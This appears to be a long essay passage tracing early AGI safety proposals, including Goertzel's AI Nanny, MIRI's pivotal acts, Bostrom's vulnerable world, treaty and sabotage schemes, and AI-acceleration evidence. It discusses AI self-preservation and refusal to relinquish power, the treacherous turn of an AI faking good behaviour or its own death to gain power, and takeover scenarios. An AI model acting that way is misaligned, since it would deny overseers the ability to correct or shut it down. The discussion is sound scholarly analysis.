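Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were much less hopeful that countries would cooperate on a ban on AI research. They argued that before an "AGI Sputnik moment", when everyone would see that human-level AI was close, governments would not give up useful software because of a speculative danger. After that moment, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and countries that ignored the ban would gain on those that obeyed. If leaders are too competitive to agree on a ban, they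 will probably also be too competitive to hand their security to a machine. The Nanny has one advantage over a treaty, since countries would have to agree only once and the Nanny would then enforce the agreement. But because the agreement would be permanent, each country would have a stronger reason to fight over the terms beforehand.

The other route involves the power bloc that Goertzel worried about in 2004. Critics asked him in 2011 whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey them alone. He replied that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them to get the password. An open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger further. The threat of torture is a weak safeguard, because once the Nanny was running, developers with a secret override would have the world's surveillance systems and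 robots to protect them.

Goertzel's preferred answer was openness. In 2015 he attacked Bostrom for considering a small, isolated AI project under United Nations control. (Bostrom later made his own case for global surveillance.) Goertzel quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called such a plan "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the chosen few. Goertzel's own 2004 essay had suggested a small group inside the United Nations as one possible builder of the Steward. Open development would let outsiders look for hidden overrides and design faults, but it would also give the plans for a slightly superhuman AI to everyone, including people who would rather build one without the restrictions.

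### If the guardian is wrong, or will not leave

The Nanny could miss a real threat, and with self-replicating technology a single miss may be enough to kill everyone. It could also mistake harmless work for a threat and suppress a vaccine or a new kind of computer, and people might never learn what they had lost. Making the Nanny more suspicious would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second. Since extinction is so much worse than a lost invention, a Nanny that weighed the two sensibly would suppress a great deal of harmless research.

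Its goals include two protections against such errors, but both are incomplete. The rule about majorities does little to protect minorities, since most people might be content for the Nanny to alter the brains of a few dozen AI researchers, especially if it had warned them that the researchers could kill everyone. The rule could also prevent the Nanny from acting against a real danger that most people refused to believe in, and Goertzel did not say which goal should come first. The other protection, openness to correction, fails if the Nanny misunderstands what it means to be open-minded. Goertzel admitted this, called it "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and advised people to get a feel for the Nanny before giving it much power. He replied "Oops" when asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, too late to undo the mistake.

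Goertzel was more confident that the Nanny would give up power on time. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and try to preserve itself. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no rivals unless somebody got past its defences or aliens arrived.

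This reply misses an important part of Omohundro's argument. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, resources and survival are useful for achieving nearly any goal, whether or not there are rivals. The Nanny's other goals are to keep people safe and healthy, and it can't do either after handing over the world. Even without greed, it might sincerely conclude that every proposed successor was too dangerous and postpone the handover for another century, or it might obey the instruction literally by building a slightly more intelligent copy of itself and handing control to that. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the duty to leave outweigh all its other goals, and then it would hand over on schedule even to a successor that really was dangerous.

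People could do little about a Nanny that stayed in power, because it would control the robots and see any rebellion coming. An off switch that it could not disable would let people stop it, and the Steward's dependence on human help might have provided one. But whoever held the switch could also threaten to shut down a good Nanny, removing the world's only protection. They would then have the power that Goertzel wanted to keep away from any single bloc.

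## What later AI safety thinking took over

Nobody built a Sysop or an AI Nanny, and no government created Hibbard's inspectorate. But several people who had argued about these plans went on to run institutes, write influential books and start AI companies, so some of their ideas can be traced from person to person. Other later ideas only resemble the early ones. For example, people who fear cheap, self-spreading weapons will probably think of surveillance even if they haven't read each other's work.

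### How the Singularity Institute stopped trying to build AI

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In early 2013 it renamed itself MIRI and changed its purpose to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect on the world. It would build such intelligence itself only if necessary. Muehlhauser hoped it would never have to, but Yudkowsky still usually assumed that MIRI or a very similar group would build it.

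MIRI began a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of the results secret. By the end of 2020, its leaders had lost confidence in the work. Since 2023 MIRI has mainly campaigned for an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI. In May 2026 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about whether chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and a deal between the United States and China could gain time. Hibbard had sent a fairly similar list of measures to people around the Institute in 2003.

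Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that the original plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw in its AI. The plan was pointless if the team was careful enough to admit this and never launched, and reckless if it launched anyway. Dai added that most of the world would have objected if asked. Dai had suggested in 2004 that the Institute publicise the danger and study ways of making people more intelligent first.

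Steven Byrnes replied that any group that builds the first superhuman AI, even a large international project, will face the same problems, so listing them does not show that a small team was the worse choice. He also doubted that extra geniuses would help, since existing ones had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. These are good replies if somebody is certain to build superhuman AI soon, but Dai has the better case if people can delay it for long. MIRI's present strategy depends on such a delay.

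### From the mailing lists to Oxford and DeepMind

Members of the early AGI community were closer than their disagreements suggest. Drexler and Goertzel both wrote endorsements for the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which Goertzel called the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Goertzel later served as the Institute's director of research, although he never accepted the central fear behind its work.

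Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and both Drexler and Anders Sandberg, another regular on the Extropians list, worked there. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) records that Yudkowsky asked for comments that year on two chapters he was writing for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book Bostrom was editing. Hibbard objected to the chapter that criticised his work, and Yudkowsky answered him on SL4, the Extropians list, the AGI list and a transhumanist list at once, so the academic literature on AI risk began partly as an argument on mailing lists.

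Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has an equally well-documented connection with the Singularity Institute. In a comment under Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, a reader recalled attending a 2011 workshop on the unfinished book at the prompting of Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute. The book uses Bostrom's own concept of the singleton and discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for giving an AI good goals. At least one of its ideas is older than the lists. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the danger that an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win, and Muehlhauser found a version of it in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, where a program fakes its own death so that it can gather power in secret.

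*Superintelligence* reached people the mailing lists had never reached. Elon Musk recommended it in 2014 and Sam Altman in early 2015, and both helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

Shane Legg worked at Goertzel's company before doing a doctorate on machine intelligence. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought four years later. Dai, citing a press article, reported that a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 had introduced Legg to the idea of AGI, and that Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai believes that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Byrnes doubts this, arguing that DeepMind chose a very different technical approach and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis probably expected the Institute to fail. Byrnes thought it more plausible that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had sped things up.

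Altman's testimony fits Byrnes's version better. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, but the direction of the influence is hard to dispute. Some people who heard that superhuman AI was possible and dangerous concluded that they should build it themselves, as Yudkowsky had in 1999.

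### One act instead of permanent rule

By the mid-2010s Yudkowsky had replaced the all-powerful guardian with a "task AI", a system just capable enough to do one large job and built to accept correction while doing it. The job would be a "pivotal act", one that decisively improves humanity's chances. In the usual version, a team uses its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. People can then take as long as they need to work out how to build a fully benevolent AI.

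One example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each copy would have more than 800 years to work on AI safety. Another is an AI that melts every graphics processor in the world, because AI developers need these chips. Yudkowsky knew this example was unrealistic and chose it to give people an idea of the scale. A participant in MIRI's internal discussions, quoted under Dai's essay, had suggested using an AI to make billions of dollars, and was told that the act had to be much bigger.

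Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that such an act is necessary, because one careful developer cannot save the world if a careless one builds AGI soon afterwards. In 2021 he had said the gap might be three months to two years. *AGI Ruin* also argued that nobody had found an act weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to work.

The pivotal act certainly descends from the Sysop, since both have the same author. Its structure is closer to Goertzel's AI Nanny, however, because both plans use a limited AI to suspend dangerous research until people know how to proceed. MIRI's staff knew the Nanny well, having debated it with Goertzel in 2012, but that doesn't prove they borrowed from it. Their objection to the Nanny also applies to their own plan, since an AI that can destroy every advanced chip on Earth without hurting anyone must understand a great deal about what counts as hurting someone.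 The task AI has the advantage that it stops when its job is done, so unlike the Nanny, it need not interpret the wishes of the majority for 200 years.

People close to MIRI disagree about how seriously it meant to carry out such an act. One commenter on Dai's essay said MIRI deliberately switched, in about 2016, from designing a sovereign AI to designing a minimal one that could stabilise the world. Another, who had spent a decade around MIRI's researchers, remembered more modest aims, such as making technical progress, building the field and helping decision-makers think clearly.

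In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch accepted that the world needs the outcome but objected to a single laboratory planning to achieve it alone. He thought that many institutions could achieve it together, though with great difficulty, and that this would create safer relations between laboratories and armed forces. Other critics expected the nearest government to arrest the team and take over its AI as soon as it acted. Goertzel faced much the same problem with the power bloc that might install his Steward, and choosing a smaller task does not remove it.

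The 2025 blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* traces both the Sysop and Yudkowsky's later warnings to the same absolutism. Yudkowsky has always preferred complete solutions, but partial ones are not much use if a single failure would kill everyone. His critics therefore need to show that this premise is wrong.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom made the most careful later case for a guardian, though he did not require it to be an AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot uninvent a technology once it has.

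His main example is "easy nukes". Physicists discovered in the twentieth century that a nuclear bomb needs materials that are very hard to make. If they had found instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, cities could hardly have survived. People had no way of knowing beforehand that a bomb would be so hard to make.

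The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

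- States have a limited ability to stop individuals before they act.
- The world has a limited ability to stop states from harming one another, or to solve problems that need them all to cooperate.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Changing people's motives, which Goertzel had dismissed in 2004, does not help much here. If one person in a million would set off an easily made bomb, the world has about 8,000 such people, and a programme that reformed 99 per cent of them would still leave 80. Bostrom therefore concentrates on the other two features. A vulnerable world would need preventive policing good enough to catch almost all such individuals in time, and effective global government to restrain states.

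To illustrate what this policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone being required to wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom makes the name deliberately Orwellian and warns that such a system could protect a tyranny or misjudge what is dangerous. But he argues that the possibility of a black ball gives people some reason to develop the capacity for mass surveillance in advance, because there may be no time to do so afterwards. Hughes had wanted his proposed inspection agencies set up early for the same reason.

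Bostrom's necklace is milder than Goertzel's Steward, which would have read people's thoughts, but the reasoning behind them is nearly identical. Bostrom need not have taken it from Goertzel. In 2002 he had already listed ways humanity might destroy itself, and anyone on the Extropians list in the 1990s would have known the premise that destructive power was becoming easier to obtain.

The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom does not claim to know that any undiscovered technology would destroy civilization by default. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still reject the surveillance necklaces because they think permanent worldwide tyranny is more likely than easily made nuclear weapons. Surveillance on this scale might even be a civilization-destroying technology itself, since it could let one bad government rule the whole world with no prospect of revolt. Some of Bostrom's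 other measures, such as better oversight of biological laboratories and differential technological development, restrict freedom much less, and people can adopt them without deciding whether the hypothesis is true.

### Yudkowsky accepts enforcement

In September 2000 Yudkowsky told Leitl that "any system of coercion" would only make the situation worse, and added that he hoped everyone on the list believed in free enterprise. In March 2023 he called in TIME for governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and set a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any one AI. The limit would fall as training methods became more efficient, and governments and armies would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

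In both 2000 and 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that humanity will get only one attempt at superhuman AI. In 2000 he concluded from this that people should trust the engineer. In 2023 he argued that nobody should make the attempt, because people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. He had changed his opinion of the engineers, who were building systems out of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" and, in his view, had no plan for making them safe.

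Yudkowsky's reasoning is now close to that of Leitl, who weighed the mistake of killing a few researchers against the mistake of letting everyone die. Yudkowsky had once objected that a mistaken strike might destroy a protective AI, but this no longer applied once he stopped expecting anyone to build one in time.

He still rejects Leitl's rule in one important respect. In notes added to the article in the following days, he distinguished lawful force, used by a state or alliance under published rules, from unlawful force, used by individuals on their own judgement. He also denied recommending nuclear strikes. The alliance would use conventional bombs, but it should be ready to attack even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted the alliance to make its threat explicit because he blamed both world wars on uncertainty about what would make countries fight.

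The distinction addresses the fear that activists would start bombing laboratories. It is less convincing to a country under attack that never agreed to the rules. Yudkowsky conceded that treaties usually bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

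He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is roughly eight times the computing power threshold in Hibbard's 2003 draft law. They also want to ban the publication of research into more efficient AI methods, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. This ban comes closer than anything else in the later literature to Joy's original call for limits on knowledge itself.

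### Sabotage between rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also considers attacks on data centres, but by rival states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a state that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of its AI could get everyone killed. Rivals would sabotage any attempt at such a monopoly, first by hacking or spying and, as a last resort, by bombing.

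Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already partly describes the current situation, and they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects are out of bounds, helping each side see more of what the other is doing, and building data centres away from cities. They also propose controls to keep AI chips and models away from terrorists.

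Like Leitl's rule, this scheme leaves the decision to whoever has the weapons. The likeness is probably a coincidence, since the scheme is openly modelled on nuclear deterrence. It has the practical advantage of needing no world treaty, because each state acts from self-interest. But it threatens only a state that tries to pull far ahead. If several countries advanced towards superhuman AI at the same speed, none would have a clear reason to strike, whereas Yudkowsky's ban would apply to all of them.

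### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Dai). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

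This ban is a form of relinquishment, but much narrower than Joy's. It leaves out nanotechnology and genetics and allows AI research that stops short of superintelligence, so its scope is closer to that of Kurzweil's fine-grained version. It also sets conditions for ending the ban, which Joy never did. The second condition, that people want the technology, addresses an old complaint about Yudkowsky's early plan, that a handful of people would decide for everyone. Even the objection from More, that six billion people would never agree to give up a technology, is somewhat weaker here, because the ban can end when scientists think the technology is safe and people want it.

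The statement does not explain who would measure the consensus or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. It also faces Drexler's 1986 doubt that ordinary AI might turn into superintelligence through small, useful steps, with no obvious place to stop.

Later AI safety thinking has its documented origins in the Singularity Institute rather than in Bill Joy's work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He donated to the Singularity Institute and then helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI principles at Asilomar, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

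### Defence without a central authority

The Foresight Institute never joined the campaign for a ban. *Gaming the Future* (2022), by its president Allison Duettmann, its co-founder Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller, proposed ways to make a world of many competing powers safer. In the 1980s, Miller had written with Drexler about markets inside computers. The book still uses the term "active shield", but its shields are "multipolar", meaning that many parties run them and watch one another. It also strongly emphasizes software secure enough to contain or resist an attacker, so that people and AIs can cooperate without trusting each other.

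A 2022 review, *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, found the book very optimistic about how cooperative AIs would be. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that one successful aggressor is enough, a point that goes back to his card game with the ace of spades.

Miller and Yudkowsky later argued about it for four hours, with Peterson as moderator. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller opposed an international ban because he thought it would raise the chance of a superintelligent singleton, which he considered the greatest danger of all. A ban needs a strong authority to enforce it, and if that authority or a secret project then builds superintelligence, it has no rivals to restrain it. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists seL4 and Rowhammer among their technical topics. seL4 is the core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that it works as specified.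 Rowhammer is an attack that reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that neighbouring bits change. Together they illustrate the problem with relying on secure software, since a proof about software assumes that the hardware works properly, and a clever attacker will look for such assumptions.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached similar conclusions in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his approach "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism, and wrote that the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. The last refers to Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they do not put one group in charge. His examples include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, quickly developed vaccines, secure software and tools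 for checking claims online.

Defenses such as air filters are much safer than Drexler's shield, since they cannot attack anybody and nobody has to control them all at once. They also work against natural disease, so they are worth having even if no attack comes. They do far less against a hostile superintelligence, which Buterin gave about a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity.

In a sequel published in January 2025, Buterin therefore described an emergency measure under which AI chips would need fresh permission every week from several international bodies. If the danger became acute, these bodies could withhold permission and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Hibbard had suggested chips that shut themselves down without an inspection certificate. Buterin's permission would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured user.

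### The Extropians meet again

More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the designer Natasha Vita-More debated AI online on 9 January 2026. Vita-More's invitation, *AI and Human Change*, described them as "longtime friends with different views".

More's position had barely changed since his reply to Joy. According to Mindplex, he argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI might prevent those deaths, so delaying AGI also harms people. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, adds that he thought only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI. He also asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would treat humans much as an AI with one such goal would.

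Sandberg thought that several layers of imperfect safeguards might be good enough. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes in different places. Drexler's warning about his sealed laboratory applies here, because an intelligent opponent would search for a flaw that all the layers share. Sandberg admitted that the layers would eventually fail, but thought the practical question was whether people could add enough of them.

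Vita-More wanted people and AIs to make concessions to each other. Her Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky's side of turning "possibility into inevitability", nearly the same complaint Goertzel had made about Bostrom. It also announces a further discussion, with Goertzel as one of the speakers.

Yudkowsky's views had changed far more than the others'. He had once hoped to build a Friendly AI by 2010, and now regarded the project as a failure because the field had adopted opaque methods. He no longer had much confidence even in a transparent design. When Vita-More asked about countries that broke an agreement, he imagined the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons.

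Yudkowsky had also moved towards Leitl's view of uploading. At the debate he expressed some hope for a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads, who would alter one member of the group at a time and watch the results. This partly answers Finney's worry that one upload might race ahead of the rest, as long as the other 99 can still stop the one they have altered.

Yudkowsky said the four of them differed over predictions, not values. That seems too generous, at least to More, who wrote in 2000 that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival.

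### What became of grey goo

None of the four treated runaway nanotechnology as the main danger, although it had been Yudkowsky's chief reason for hurrying in 1999. The change came gradually. At a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from nanotechnological weapons, the same as from superintelligent AI, but only 0.5 per cent from a nanotechnological accident. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord of the same institute put the risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology.

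In 2012 Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk with both institutes, explained his reasons in the LessWrong discussion *Against "AI risk"*. He had read decades of work from the Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and was "not very impressed" by the case that nanotechnology could end humanity, or by the opportunities to reduce the risk. He took engineered disease more seriously, but thought it less likely than AI to kill everyone and less neglected, since governments and the Gates Foundation already paid attention to it. He added that Yudkowsky often named nanotechnology as the danger he would work on if AI proved impossible.

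Yudkowsky's article for TIME mentions nanotechnology only as something an AI might use. He imagines a superhuman AI emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and eventually developing molecular manufacturing. He now expects the AI to be the attacker, so nanotechnology no longer gives him a reason to build AI quickly.

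## Which danger would come first, and how fast

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly because he expected something worse to arrive before it. Many early disagreements depended on expectations like this. Two people who had the same values and feared the same machines could still recommend opposite policies if one expected assemblers in ten years and the other in a hundred.

If assemblers are close and no defence can be ready in time, rushing a Friendly AI makes sense even when the AI is quite likely to go wrong. If AI instead improves over decades, in visible products, there is time for voters to demand inspectors and for the inspectors to learn their job. Goertzel's AI Nanny needs a long period in which people can build an AI that is smarter than they are but stays at that level. A hard takeoff leaves no time for any of this, so unless the inspectors or the Nanny are already in place, the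 outcome depends on how well the first AI to take off was designed.

### The dates behind the rush

In March 1999 Yudkowsky posted his predicted dates to the Extropians list, and another member, den Otter, quoted them in a reply. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humans, although his own planned AI, Elisson, might do so by 2006 if everything went well. On his most realistic figures, the weapons would arrive at least five years before the AI.

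Unlike Yudkowsky, Den Otter thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a contest with a superintelligence would be "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars and to delay the Singularity by almost any means. Yudkowsky answered that he would choose a superintelligence over "ravenous goo", because the superintelligence might be kind and the goo could not. He concluded that people had better odds with a fast AI almost regardless of how likely AIs were to be hostile.

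This conclusion holds only if the alternative is goo. Yudkowsky put the chance of a world with neither danger at practically zero, but people have now lived in such a world for 27 years. He probably meant that one of them would come eventually, which may be true but is not a reason to hurry.

Yudkowsky and den Otter were still arguing that August. Yudkowsky wrote that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons. He feared that once the basic machine existed, "one guy, in a lab" could have a complete arsenal within hours. Den Otter replied that a superintelligence would be far more dangerous than goo because it could keep inventing ways round a defence, while decoys might fool simple replicators. Den Otter expected to know within 30 years which of them was right.

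In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress and without help from the others. For nanotechnology, he began with expert guesses, including a prediction of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler, and adjusted them for recent news. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040, and thought only AI was close enough to overtake nanotechnology.

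Den Otter had found this odd, because if Drexler's machines were to follow within a year of the first assembler, as Yudkowsky also believed, uploading should not take another 25 years. Yudkowsky's method makes sense for deciding what could arrive before nanotechnology, since only technologies that do not need it could come first. But it doesn't help predict what would happen afterwards if people survived. Although he gave precise dates for nanotechnology, he admitted in the plan that he could find no account of the stages it would go through or how long the software for each would take.

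### How the forecasts turned out

Others on the list made forecasts too. In October 2000 the newly founded Singularity Institute published a guess about its own AI, but said the guess depended heavily on funding. That month Leitl wrote that he would be very surprised if primitive, self-assembling molecular circuits did not appear within 20 years. A day later, when another member objected that the Singularity might as easily come in 2520, Leitl replied that people could still assign probabilities, and gave his own.

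| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | It did not come before 2005. The rest of the range is still open. |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999: humanity has at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving | Humanity has survived so far, but the estimate had no end date. |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999: nanotechnological war before 2015 | There was no such war, and nobody has the weapons. |
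| Yudkowsky, March 1999: a seed AI surpasses humans in 2020, or in 2006 at the earliest | Neither happened. |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology arrives between 2002 and 2020 | Nobody has built an assembler. |
| Singularity Institute, 2000: its own AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The Institute never built one and later stopped trying. |
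| Leitl, 2000: primitive self-assembling molecular circuits within 20 years | Laboratories have made simple molecular devices, but chipmakers still pattern silicon with light. |
| Leitl, 2000: the Singularity most likely slightly after 2020, and almost certainly before 2050 | Still open. |

Humanity's survival is by itself only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 30 per cent chance. Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology is easier to judge. He gave at most a 5 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2020, and it still has not arrived. This was the forecast that mattered most to his plan. His date for AI was also wrong, but by much less if AI continues on its present course.

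Leitl wrongly predicted that chipmakers would need molecular circuits by about 2014 to keep packing in more components at the same rate. But he correctly saw a lot of unused potential in existing methods, such as putting memory on the chip and doing many calculations in parallel. Today's AI chips get much of their speed in these ways. He was less accurate about software, believing that only artificial evolution could produce complex, adaptable systems.

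Vinge's and Leitl's forecasts of the Singularity itself have held up best. Both gave wide ranges, which are harder to get wrong, and neither depended on assemblers arriving by a particular date.

### Where assemblers stand

Nanotechnology has made little visible progress towards Drexler's machines. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed the field in about 2015 and found no scientific consensus on whether such machines were possible. At the time, the US government was budgeting more than $1.5 billion a year for nanotechnology in the broad sense, but nobody was running a focused programme to build a nanofactory.

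Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* records that Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build one in that time. Those ten years have passed without one. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the interviewers.

Drexler described a range of technologies from "soft" to "hard". At the soft end, molecules such as DNA assemble themselves in water. They are fairly easy to make with existing methods but hard to design. At the hard end are stiff machine parts of materials like diamond, which are simple to design but which nobody can make yet. Drexler wanted to start with a soft device that worked like a microscopic 3D printer and use it to build harder, more capable machines step by step.

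The experts disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about what was feasible and how to get there. The physicist Richard Jones thought the science was hard, although he estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. If Drexler is right, a rich sponsor could speed up progress considerably, and so could an AI able to settle the open design questions. If Jones is right, money and better designs will help less, because researchers will still have to do many slow experiments.

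Open Philanthropy's interviewees also thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous machines approaching, unless somebody ran a secret crash programme. This makes the first assembler less likely to come as a surprise, though it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's fear of what one person could do after it is built. Drexler and Chris Phoenix expected other dangers from the technology well before grey goo, and Open Philanthropy was most concerned about cheap drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium.

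AI has therefore come first, without anyone needing to win the race that Yudkowsky planned for. If the danger from nanotechnology is small or distant, it is worth spending more time on AI safety, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. The two technologies may be connected, since Bostrom expected in 2002 that superintelligence would make nanotechnology advance much faster. If he was right, fear of assemblers is a poor reason to build AI sooner.

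### AI as a commercial product

In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead suggested to the Extropians that a self-improving AI would proceed at its own pace. Yudkowsky replied that the process had to run away, because otherwise even human-level AI would take "eight centuries of programming". He assumed that people would have to write a mind by hand. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks acquired abilities nobody had programmed. AI came to match skilled people at many tasks without a runaway process.

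This is closer to what Finney expected, with companies selling each improved version and the public seeing what it could do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, increased their revenue 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. By the time he wrote, it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing public share offerings that might break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

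Finney was less accurate about how much the public would see. Axios also reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. There are good reasons for this restriction, but it means ordinary customers cannot tell from the product what the model can do. They know even less about unreleased models, which matter most if AI is speeding up its own development.

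### How much AI is speeding up AI

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a clear test of success) about twice as fast as it had on average from March 2024 to October 2025.

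Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but considered this very uncertain.

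Even the lower figures are evidence against one part of Finney's argument. He thought that self-improvement could not take off until people had built a superhuman AI by themselves, but AI now seems to be speeding up AI research while people still direct much of the work. This is not a hard takeoff, though, because even at twice the old rate, important advances are still months apart, and a government that wanted to act could do so in that time.

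But the rate may change. If it doubled every year from now on, which METR's data do not establish, then in a little under five years a single week would bring as much progress as a whole year did before the speed-up. Governments would have several years in which regulation looked feasible, then a short period in which it was not. If the rate instead levelled off at two or three times the old one, as it might if experiments and computing power became the bottleneck, governments would have much longer. We cannot tell from one year's acceleration which of these will happen.

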